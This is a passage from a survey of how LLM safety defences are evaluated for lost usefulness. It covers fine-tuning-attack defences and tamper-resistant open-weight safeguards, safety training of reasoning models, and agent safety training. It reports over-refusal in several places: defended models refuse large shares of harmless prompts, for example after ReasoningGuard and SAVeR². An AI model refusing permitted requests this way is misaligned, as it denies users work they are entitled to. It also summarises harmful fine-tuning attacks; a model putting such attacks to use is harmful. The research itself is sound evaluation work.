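In the 2024 comparison, the best and worst methods on SST-2 differ by 1.4 points, or twelve of the 872 film reviews. That gap could easily be chance, because sampling 872 reviews gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for a model that is right 93% of the time. The methods differ widely in safety, but their sentiment scores cluster near the top of the scale. Their AG News scores vary a little more, by four to five points.

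How closely the scores cluster depends partly on how much training the models get. When the customer supplied 500 examples instead of 1,000, SST-2 scores ranged from 85.4% for undefended training to 92.7% for Booster. After longer training, the models had learned the task under every method and the differences nearly disappeared. A test with fewer training examples could therefore distinguish the methods better, but only by how quickly models learn to classify film reviews.

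Severe damage does appear in sentiment scores. *Vaccine* compares its method with EWC, an older technique that penalises any change to the safety-trained model's weights. EWC lowered the SST-2 sentiment score from 94.8% to 87.4% and the GSM8K mathematics score from 23.4% to 5.8%, a loss of three quarters. Someone who saw only the sentiment score would have noticed the damage but would not have guessed how large the loss in mathematics was.

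Papers still use these tasks, including SST-2 and AG News in *Safety Anchor* (2026). That paper describes a defence that cut the average share of harmful replies from 70.7% to 5.7%, with fine-tuning accuracy comparable to undefended training. A rival method, DeepAlign, lost accuracy on both SST-2 and AG News, so these tasks can reveal a poor defence. However, similar scores near the maximum are weak evidence that two defences are equally good.

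### School mathematics separates them better

GSM8K scores leave plenty of room for improvement. In the 2024 comparison, the gap between Lisa at 12.0% and Booster at 17.1% is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The scores in between, from 15.2% to 16.1%, are too close together to rank.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran GSM8K on two stronger models and averaged each result over three training runs.

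| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10.9% | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Vaccine | 11.7% | 62.2% | 54.4% |
| Lisa | 9.2% | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| Booster | 16.3% | 68.6% | 59.0% |
| Antibody | 15.1% | 67.3% | 57.4% |

Booster comes first and Antibody second on all three models, which would be unlikely if the test measured only noise. But on SST-2 with Llama-2-7B, Antibody comes first and Booster falls just behind undefended training.

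The older models are a poor choice for this test because they can barely do the problems. A model that scores 11% can lose at most 11 points, so even a large relative loss looks small. In *Lisa*, the method lowered the average GSM8K score of three models from 17.7% to 16.1%. Mistral-7B improved, but Llama-2-7B fell from 22.1% to 17.9%, and the small model OPT-2.7B lost almost two thirds of its score, falling from 6.6% to 2.4%.

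AlpacaEval should in principle be the broadest of the four tests, since its prompts cover many kinds of request. But with only 105 or 122 prompts, its standard error is between four and five points. Antibody's 3.3-point loss on AlpacaEval comes from a single training run and could be a real effect or noise.

### The undefended model had already lost ability

The comparisons also depend on what "undefended" means. Before the customer's training, the researchers taught that model to refuse, and this step can do damage of its own. *Lisa* includes a version of Mistral-7B that skipped it:

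| Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 94.2% | 91.5% | 34.6% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary safety training ("undefended") | 93.9% | 91.9% | 24.3% | 45.6% |
| Vaccine | 81.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Lisa | 96.0% | 89.6% | 28.0% | 41.4% |

Ordinary safety training lowered the GSM8K score by ten points, while the two classification scores changed by less than half a point. Lisa scored 28.0% on GSM8K, almost four points above the undefended model but more than six below the model without safety training. A customer choosing between a protected and an unprotected service would care about the six-point loss. The table also shows that Vaccine, which did almost no harm to Llama-2-7B, badly damaged Mistral-7B at the settings in this study.

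Overtraining on refusals may explain why some defended models beat the undefended one. *Booster* suggests that ordinary safety training makes the model refuse even harmless questions. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the undefended model scored 81.5% on SST-2, against 92.9% with Booster. When 5% of the data was harmful, the undefended model's score rose to 91.7%, perhaps because the harmful examples helped it unlearn its refusals. If so, Booster's higher accuracy comes at least partly from starting with a model that refuses fewer harmless questions, and it need not mean that the defence helps a model without this problem learn better.

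### General abilities after the same defences

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt seven defences that prepare a model in advance, and tested the prepared models before any customer had trained them. It measured utility with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The model writes a reply and a program looks for the letter of its answer, so bad formatting also lowers the score.

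With Booster at its default settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell 14 points from about 45%. A search for better settings reduced the loss to 8 points. In Booster's own paper, average accuracy on its four tasks was higher than with undefended training. The results are compatible because the earlier tests measured whether a model could learn a new task, while the later one measured what it could already do. The earlier tests also started from Llama-2-7B, a base model with few existing abilities to lose, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through Meta's full post-training, as in the SecAlign experiments.

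T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only some layers, did far more damage. It reduced the MMLU-Pro scores of two Llama-3-8B models from around 40% to 7–9%, slightly below the score expected from guessing. The Instruct version often copied one of the worked examples in the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Without worked examples, it scored 7% and refused many questions needlessly. T-Vaccine's developers had measured utility only after fine-tuning on particular tasks, and Hossain and colleagues note that the method may not have been meant to keep the model useful before fine-tuning. That is a fair defence, but a company could not offer the prepared model as a general assistant.

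CTRL, another method, scored equally badly on the Llama models, but the method itself probably did not cause this. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer, and ordinary training on the same data without the rewriting also ruined the model. Hossain and colleagues did not report such a control for T-Vaccine or Booster, so the losses with those methods may also come partly from the extra training rather than from the protective part of the method.

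Hossain and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro as their single utility test because scores on other tests tended to fall with it. In 28 cases where an attack lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least a tenth, scores on tests of instruction-following, chat, mathematics and programming each fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to check for broad damage from attacks, but it is weaker support for using it on defences, which may damage different abilities.

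### Safeguards for models with open weights

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model even after an attacker fine-tunes it. It first scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text, much as RMU does, then repeatedly simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them. Its developers disclosed a sizeable fall in the model's MMLU score, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

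*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports more tests on two released versions, both made to forget dangerous biology.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
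| HumanEval (Python programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Perplexity of replies to basic biology questions (lower is more fluent) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The model's MMLU score suggests that it was noticeably worse but still usable. Its GSM8K score shows that it could no longer do school mathematics, and Qi and colleagues found that its replies to many of the test questions were nonsense. The drop in its MT-Bench score, from 6.8 to 5.3, barely reflects how bad its mathematics and programming had become.

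MMLU also fails to reflect the differences between the two versions of TAR, whose scores are less than a point apart. TAR's developers found that biology texts had contaminated the first version's retain set, and removed them for the second. Training then removed the dangerous knowledge more reliably, and the model recovered some ability in programming and reasoning. But it began to give garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", one of 100 that Qi and colleagues wrote. The biology texts had apparently preserved knowledge of harmless biology as well as dangerous biology.

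Like some of the jailbreak defences, TAR also raised a risk it was not meant to change. The share of unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that the model fulfilled rose from 22.2% to 58.3% in the first version and to 32.2% in the second.

Hossain and colleagues measured a released TAR model at about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the original. The model gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, often writing out an option's text instead. When a judge model marked the replies by their meaning, the score rose to 24%. Formatting therefore accounts for roughly six of the 27 lost points, and wrong answers account for the rest.

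RepNoise did much better on utility in the 2024 comparison on Llama-2-7B, with 93.0% on SST-2, 85.5% on AG News, 16.1% on GSM8K and 41.8% on AlpacaEval, all close to the undefended scores. But in those runs it lowered the average share of harmful replies only from 30.0% to 28.1%. A defence that changes so little would be expected to preserve utility, so these scores are little evidence that utility would hold up at a setting strong enough to work.

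### When lost ability distorts the safety score

A damaged model can also get a misleading safety score. Hossain and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. After attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76, while the version with 8 billion averaged 0.84. The two models refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, so the small model looks safer only because its harmful answers were worse.

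Part of TAR's better safety score reflects real resistance to attacks. After attacks, the released TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, the TAR model fails at school mathematics, which is a large loss of usefulness for that gain in safety.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should set a goal for the customer's task before comparing safety. Otherwise they may compare a well-trained model with one that has hardly learned anything. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, using only harmless data, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They then tried SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the weight changes after training. It computes the direction in which weights differ between a safety-trained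 model and its counterpart without safety training, then corrects any changes that depart too far from that direction.

Each cell below gives accuracy on the task, then the share of replies to 1,840 harmful prompts that Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier, labeled unsafe. All results are for Llama-3.1-8B. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Science10k has harder science questions that require written reasoning.

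| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA, safest version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.0% / 5.1% | 90.8% / 7.8% | 90.4% / 7.1% | 90.7% / 10.0% |
| ARC | 76.4% / 5.1% | 85.6% / 6.5% | 82.8% / 1.8% | 85.6% / 5.2% |
| Science10k | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 67.7% / 3.3% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| GSM8K | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |

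On GSM8K, the safest version kept only about a sixth of the improvement from fine-tuning. The most accurate version kept nearly all of it and gave only about a dozen more unsafe replies out of 1,840. A researcher who looked only at safety would therefore choose a model that had barely learned the task. Testing accuracy only on BoolQ would miss this loss, because BoolQ accuracy hardly fell in any version. The effect on accuracy also depends on the model. On both Qwen models, the most accurate SafeLoRA version did better on GSM8K than ordinary fine-tuning.

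Broken replies made one model look less safe than it was. Training on ARC rewards a model for answering with a single letter, and a Qwen model trained this way also answered harmful questions with single letters. Such replies can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier misclassified a lack of ability as a lack of safety, probably because such replies were unlike anything in its training data.

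Llama Guard classified 48.7% of replies from the most accurate ARC-trained version of Qwen-3-4B as unsafe, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning. With SafeLoRA, the rate was about 5%. Some of this apparent gain in safety may come from the model writing readable sentences again, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of replies alongside any safety score.

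## Safety training of reasoning models, where the choice of test changes the verdict

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, which helps them with mathematics and programming but can make them less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, which has 8 billion.

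Developers therefore often give reasoning models a further round of safety training. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the models worse at reasoning, partly because they test different models on different questions.

### Long chains and short refusals

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason with reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts, including their reasoning steps, more likely. A cheaper way to make a reasoning model is to fine-tune an ordinary model on reasoning that R1 or a similar model has written.

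R1-Llama-8B is a small model made in this cheaper way. *Reasoning Guard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows it converting 999 to base six. It divides by six repeatedly, gets 4343, and converts that back to base ten to check. Its reasoning averaged about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) on MMLU questions, 3,700 on MATH-500 and 7,600 on GPQA.

Fine-tuning a model on refusals that follow a single sentence of reasoning may teach it to stop reasoning early as well as to refuse. Fine-tuning makes every word of each training example more probable, including the words that end the reasoning. The examples contain only harmful requests, so nothing in them teaches the model to keep reasoning at length about a mathematics problem.

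### The tax on three models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this effect on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two copies, each on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The copies differed in the reasoning that came before the refusal:

- In DirectRefusal, a dataset that Huang and colleagues made themselves, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!"
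- In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the reasoning is long and different each time. For a request for classified FBI information, it considers the user's possible motives, the law, the harm a leak could do and how to decline politely.

The reasoning tests were GPQA, MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition. For the safety test, a classifier judged replies to 1,000 new harmful requests.

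| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model almost never gave a harmful reply, but it scored lower on all three tests than Qwen had before it was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered the average score by seven points and left the model far less safe than DirectRefusal did. Nearly half of that seven-point drop comes from AIME24, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve, because the average gives AIME24's 30 problems the same weight as the 500 in MATH-500. The model also answered 14 fewer questions correctly on GPQA and 21 fewer on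 MATH-500, which is better evidence that its ability declined.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time reporting GPQA as the only measure of usefulness. Each cell gives the GPQA score, then the share of harmful replies.

| Model | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.5% / 42.1% |
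| LIMO-32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.8% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, while LIMO answered sixteen fewer and became no safer.

SafeChain reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues say their results contradict this, though the two findings may be compatible. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resemble what the smaller DeepSeek model already writes, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the smaller model lost so little reasoning performance. Their experiments also used only 1,000 harmful requests from a dataset of about 40,000 examples. Testing only the DeepSeek model on GPQA would have shown almost no loss from SafeChain, while testing only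 LIMO would have shown a loss with no benefit.

### One defence, three verdicts

Wang and colleagues compared several defences on MMLU, GPQA and MATH-500. Their own method, ReasoningGuard, requires no training. After the model restates the user's question, a program inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that ends "should I even be answering this?" The program then samples several short continuations and keeps the one that has the highest attention to the inserted sentence.

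Two of the other defences do fine-tune the model. RealSafe-R1 trains it on safety reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 generated, and SAFEPATH-FT trains it to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder. On R1-Qwen-7B, RealSafe-R1 left the MMLU score at 69% and raised MATH-500 from 92.9% to 93.6%, but lowered GPQA from 53% to 46%. SAFEPATH-FT kept the GPQA and MATH-500 scores but lost ten points on MMLU.

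A paper that reported only MMLU would conclude that SAFEPATH-FT makes the model less capable and RealSafe-R1 does not. A paper that reported only GPQA would conclude the opposite, and one that reported only MATH-500 would find no loss of capability from either defence.

The pattern changes again on larger models. Self-Reminder, in the table below, is the prompt-based defence from the USEBench study.

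| Model | MMLU | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B, undefended | 85.0% | 57.0% | 96.4% |
| with RealSafe-R1 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| with Self-Reminder | 84.0% | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, undefended | 87.0% | 63.9% | 95.5% |
| with RealSafe-R1 | 86.0% | 59.0% | 79.1% |
| with Self-Reminder | 88.0% | 65.0% | 51.8% |

At 14 billion parameters, RealSafe-R1 scored eight points higher than the undefended model on GPQA but twenty points lower on MATH-500, the test that had shown no damage on the smaller model. The title of the paper that introduced RealSafe-R1 includes the phrase "without compromising reasoning capability", but whether other researchers would agree depends on the model and test they choose.

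Self-Reminder shows the widest gap between tests. On the largest model, both multiple-choice scores rose by about a point while the mathematics score fell by almost 44. The reminder may lower the mathematics score by shortening the model's reasoning. On R1-Qwen-7B, it cut the average chain from 3,000 tokens to 1,400 on MATH-500, but only from 6,700 to 6,100 on GPQA. Shorter chains can't be the whole explanation, because a defence called ThinkingI, which starts the reasoning with a sentence about being an honest assistant, shortened the chains on MATH-500 even more, yet the 14-billion-parameter model's score on that test fell by less than four points.

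Wang and colleagues tested over-refusal separately, using harmless XSTest prompts. R1-Qwen-7B fully answered 96% of them with no defense, 54% with ReasoningGuard, and 34% with RealSafe-R1. With ReasoningGuard, it refused 36% outright. These results are hard to reconcile with their statement that ReasoningGuard "effectively mitigates" over-refusal, although ReasoningGuard did better on R1-Llama-8B, where the share of full answers fell from 98% to 80%.

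### A gain of five questions

SafeDecoding, a defence that uses a safety-trained model to steer the first few words of the output, seems to make R1-Llama-8B more knowledgeable. It raised the model's MMLU score from 73% to 78%.

Wang and colleagues used random samples of each benchmark to save computing time, so their five-point gain on MMLU is less impressive than the same gain on the full benchmark would be. They don't give the sample sizes, but nearly all their MMLU and GPQA scores are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions for each. The MATH-500 scores mostly fit a sample of 110.

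The gain is therefore probably five questions, and a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points from chance alone. Even if SafeDecoding had corrected five wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, chance would produce a result that lopsided about once in sixteen tries. An earlier version of the paper gives 74% for the same model and defence. SafeDecoding also did not visibly change the safety of the final answers, since R1-Llama-8B fulfilled 75% of the direct harmful requests in SORRY-Bench with or without it. A defence that changes so little is unlikely to have taught the model anything, so the gain is most likely noise.

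The same caution applies to losses. RealSafe-R1 answered about seven fewer questions correctly on GPQA, and SAFEPATH-FT about ten fewer on MMLU. Undefended R1-Qwen-7B scored 62% on GPQA in the earlier version of the paper and 53% in the revised one, a larger difference than the drop attributed to RealSafe-R1. The results on that model show how easily a verdict can change, but they are weak evidence that either defence did harm.

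RealSafe-R1's losses of 16 and 20 points on MATH-500 are too large to be chance, even with only 110 problems. Their exact size is less certain because scores depend heavily on the test set-up. In the earlier version, undefended R1-Qwen-32B scored 76.3% on MATH-500 instead of 95.5%, and Self-Reminder lowered its score by 10 points instead of 44.

### Rewriting the safety data

If the damage comes from unfamiliar reasoning, more familiar examples should cause less of it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, had the model restate each safety example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original text if the new version was longer than 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

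The experiment used s1.1-7B with three safety training datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in STAR-1 refers to safety policies, while the reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed structure that includes an explicit judgment of whether the request is harmful. "Safe replies" is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe replies |
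|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.9% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8% | 10.2% | 26.6% | 11.5% | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9% | 65.6% | 71.1% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 31.3% | 54.3% | 66.3% | 11.0% | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 7.6% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 24.7% | 20.0% | 35.2% | 4.3% | 21.1% | 98.4% |
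| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy but reduced safety slightly. With the best rewritten version, accuracy is still nine points below the original model's, so Xie and colleagues are right to claim only to mitigate the tax.

Rewriting STAR-1 raised three of the scores but lowered MMLU-Pro from 11.0% to 7.6%. That test has 12,032 questions, so the drop isn't noise, and rewriting would seem harmful if MMLU-Pro were the only test. But the score probably doesn't measure knowledge here. The ordinary Qwen model of the same size scores 57.4%, twice the score of the original s1.1-7B, and training a model to reason is unlikely to have erased half of its knowledge. More probably, many answers were in a form the scorer couldn't use or hit the 5,000-token limit for reasoning and answer combined.

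Two further experiments support the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of unrewritten DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems grew less like the original model's. When they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The exact figures may be unreliable, because training on 600 unrewritten examples appears to have given 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

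The size of the tax also differs between studies. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues. Both studies report 35.4% on GPQA afterwards, but the loss on MATH-500 was 18 points in Xie's study and 43 in Huang's. Even before safety training, the model solved eight AIME24 problems in one study and twelve in the other. Training on rewritten data raised three of this larger model's four scores, but it solved six AIME24 problems with either version of the data.

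The best result in the paper comes from QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, QLoRA gave 98.7% safe replies and an average reasoning score of 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. It isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed, because QLoRA with unrewritten data has the same safety scores as the original model on all three sets. That run either had no effect or isn't a valid comparison.

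*ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly steers the model towards refusing so that it writes its own safety reasoning, then trains it on the result. Training on the model's own replies also helped in the Meta-SecAlign experiments on prompt injection. But familiar wording doesn't solve every problem. After ordinary training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B also answered only 49.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%.

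### Training on safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes safety training with continued training on mathematics, programming and general questions. It uses reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues had not tested. For harmful requests, a judge model rewards the model being trained for assessing the danger in its reasoning, keeping its text free of harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offering useful advice alongside the refusal.

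At each step, the training program computes a change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and one that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it replaces s with

s − [min(0, s · r) / |r|²] × r

The product s · r is negative when the safety change s and the reasoning change r oppose each other, and the formula then removes the part of s that works against r. For example, if s is (3, −1) and r is (0, 2), the product is −2 and the corrected safety change is (3, 0). The program then adds a weighted share of r.

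Sun and colleagues prove that their method removes the conflict for very small steps and limits the remaining loss for larger ones. The proof concerns the kinds of reasoning problems used in training, so it doesn't cover abilities that those problems leave out. They describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" and support this claim with five tests in the main text. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

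| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30.0% → 33.3% | 56.7% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% |
| MATH-500 | 79.8% → 77.8% | 92.8% → 93.1% | 94.0% → 93.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.3% → 13.9% | 39.8% → 33.7% | 50.0% → 51.2% |
| HumanEval | 65.2% → 72.0% | 89.6% → 90.2% | 88.4% → 90.2% |
| MMLU | 41.4% → 40.0% | 48.6% → 50.4% | 67.7% → 64.6% |
| Average | 45.9% → 47.4% | 65.5% → 64.8% | 73.4% → 73.8% |

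The averages barely move, which is a much better result than in the *Safety Tax* experiments. However, the middle model's LiveCodeBench score fell by six points, while its other four scores held or rose. The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 166 problems, so the drop is about ten problems and could be chance. The six other safety-trained versions of that model in the same table also scored below the original on this test. Safety training may harm programming, or the original model may have had a lucky run, which would skew all seven comparisons because they use the same starting score.

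The training mix includes mathematics and programming, so the tests also favour this method, just as testing on the retain set favours an unlearning method.

Over-refusal complicates the claim further. On three sets of harmless requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7%. After SAVeR² it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% with added training against over-refusal. The safety scores in the main comparison exactly match those of the version without the added training, so the capability scores above probably also come from that version, which refuses almost half of these requests. The version with the added training refuses fewer but has somewhat lower safety scores.

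Other recent claims rest on fewer tests. The main text of the SAVeR² paper reports only one ability test, MMLU, for the largest model trained with the method, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Latif and colleagues restored safety to a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, by repeatedly making random changes to its weights and adjusting the weights towards the changes that scored better on safety and helpfulness. They measured its remaining reasoning ability with a short mathematics test, MATH-200.

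MATH-200, the five reasoning tests in the main text of *SAVeR²*, and the reasoning tests used to evaluate distribution-grounded refinement all consist of self-contained questions. A model may need thousands of tokens to answer one, but it doesn't use tools or react to new information partway through. Even in the programming tests, the scoring program runs the code only after the model has finished. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues add an evaluation marked against written rubrics, but the figures they give in the main text for an eliminated tax come from single questions and short programs.

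## Safety training of agents, tested on easy tool tasks

Safety training for agents usually mixes refusals of harmful tasks with examples of ordinary tool use, so that the model learns to refuse without becoming a worse agent. One such dataset, AgentAlign, seemed to teach refusal with almost no loss of ability. But when other researchers trained a small model on the same data and tested it on harder tool tasks, it failed most of the tasks it could do before the training.

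### What an agent does, and two ways to score it

A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Suppose a user asks the model to move a report into a new folder. The model writes a call to the tool that makes folders, a program runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. When the job seems done, the model replies in ordinary text. The user may then make another request, such as to search the moved file. A turn is one request plus everything the model does before it replies.

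Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced the most common test of this skill in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its multi-turn part runs whole conversations in a simulated world of files, messages, share trades and travel bookings. Each conversation has a reference list of correct calls. As *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) explains, the scoring program checks after each turn that the simulated world is in the state the reference calls produce, and that the model has obtained the information those calls return. A conversation counts as a success only if every turn passes both checks.

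An agent can recover from a mistake within a turn. In tests for *Switchcraft* (2026), 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call. But if a turn ends with a file in the wrong folder, the whole conversation fails.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) uses a more forgiving test. It pairs each of 110 harmful agent tasks with a harmless, or benign, counterpart on the same topic. For example, the counterpart of ordering a forged passport is finding the UK consular website and reporting a lost passport by email. A program checks most of the conditions for a good score, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A judge model decides only narrow points, such as whether the email is on topic. An agent that meets some of the conditions gets partial credit. The tools don't change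 anything, so there is no final state to compare with a correct one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used AgentHarm's benign tasks to test whether jailbroken agents were still competent. They needed a baseline almost free of refusals, so they worded these tasks to make refusals unlikely. They call AgentHarm's tasks "relatively easy" and stress that the benchmark measures only basic abilities. Such a baseline is less suitable for checking safety training, which may well cause needless refusals or make an agent worse at difficult tasks.

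### AgentAlign's data and results

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, started from the observation that models which refuse harmful questions often carry out harmful agent tasks. GPT-4o mini, for example, refused about nine in ten requests in a standard set of harmful chat prompts but fewer than one in five AgentHarm tasks. They made 18,749 training examples in four steps:

1. A language model proposed sequences of one to five actions that could serve a harmful purpose, such as finding footage, making a fake video, uploading it and posting about it. Zhang and colleagues kept 240 of these sequences after a manual review.
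2. They wrote 86 simulated tools, with several for each action. Three actions with four tools each can be combined in 4³ = 64 ways, so a few sequences yield many different tasks.
3. A language model turned the combinations into instructions. It wrote harmful instructions from a sequence and its harmful purpose, and benign ones from the same sequence without that purpose. Some benign instructions were borderline, such as security testing.
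4. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals of the harmful instructions, and Mistral Large carried out the benign ones with the simulated tools. Another 4,010 examples came from two public tool-use datasets.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and tested them on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks and their 176 benign counterparts. One of the models, Functionary, is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had already specialised for tool use.

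| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign score | Benign tasks with full marks | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 35.8% → 35.8% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 16.5% → 36.4% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 21.0% → 27.3% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

The paper says the training improved safety "while minimally impacting or even positively enhancing their helpfulness". The scores on benign tasks fit that description. Partial credit doesn't explain this result, because the share of tasks with full marks also held steady or rose.

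The improvement depends on the prompt, however. Untrained Qwen scored 53.4% with the standard prompt but 69.3% with ReAct, a prompt that tells the model to reason before each action, so it already had abilities that the standard prompt didn't bring out. When ReAct was used both before and after training, all three models got slightly worse, by 1.9 points for Ministral, 3.0 for Qwen and 0.5 for Functionary. These losses are small enough to justify "minimally", but "positively enhancing" is true only with the standard prompt.

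The examples of good tool use in the training data probably account for much of the gain with the standard prompt. When Zhang and colleagues left out the benign examples, Qwen's benign score fell to about 35%, well below its score before training. A gain in one skill can also hide a loss in another, as when Functionary's average score rose even though it refused 22 benign tasks after training and only one before.

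AgentHarm's 176 benign tasks probably cover only about 44 different jobs, because each basic task appears in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint.

### A re-test on harder tasks

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) mainly studied how an agent's safety changes during a session. Their benchmark, SODA, contains 400 harmful requests, which come either at the start of a session or after up to twenty ordinary tasks. All seven models were 9 to 52 percentage points safer after twenty tasks than at the start.

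In an additional experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data and tested its tool use on 200 multi-turn BFCL conversations and 207 tasks from API-Bank, an older benchmark. The API-Bank tasks cover areas such as scheduling, banking and healthcare, and are scored by comparing the model's tool calls with the correct ones. The safety score in the table is the share of harmful requests that the agent handled safely.

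| Test | Qwen3-4B | After AgentAlign training |
|---|---|---|
| SODA, start of session | 44.1% | 91.4% |
| SODA, after twenty ordinary tasks | 72.5% | 86.2% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | 60.8% | 100.0% |
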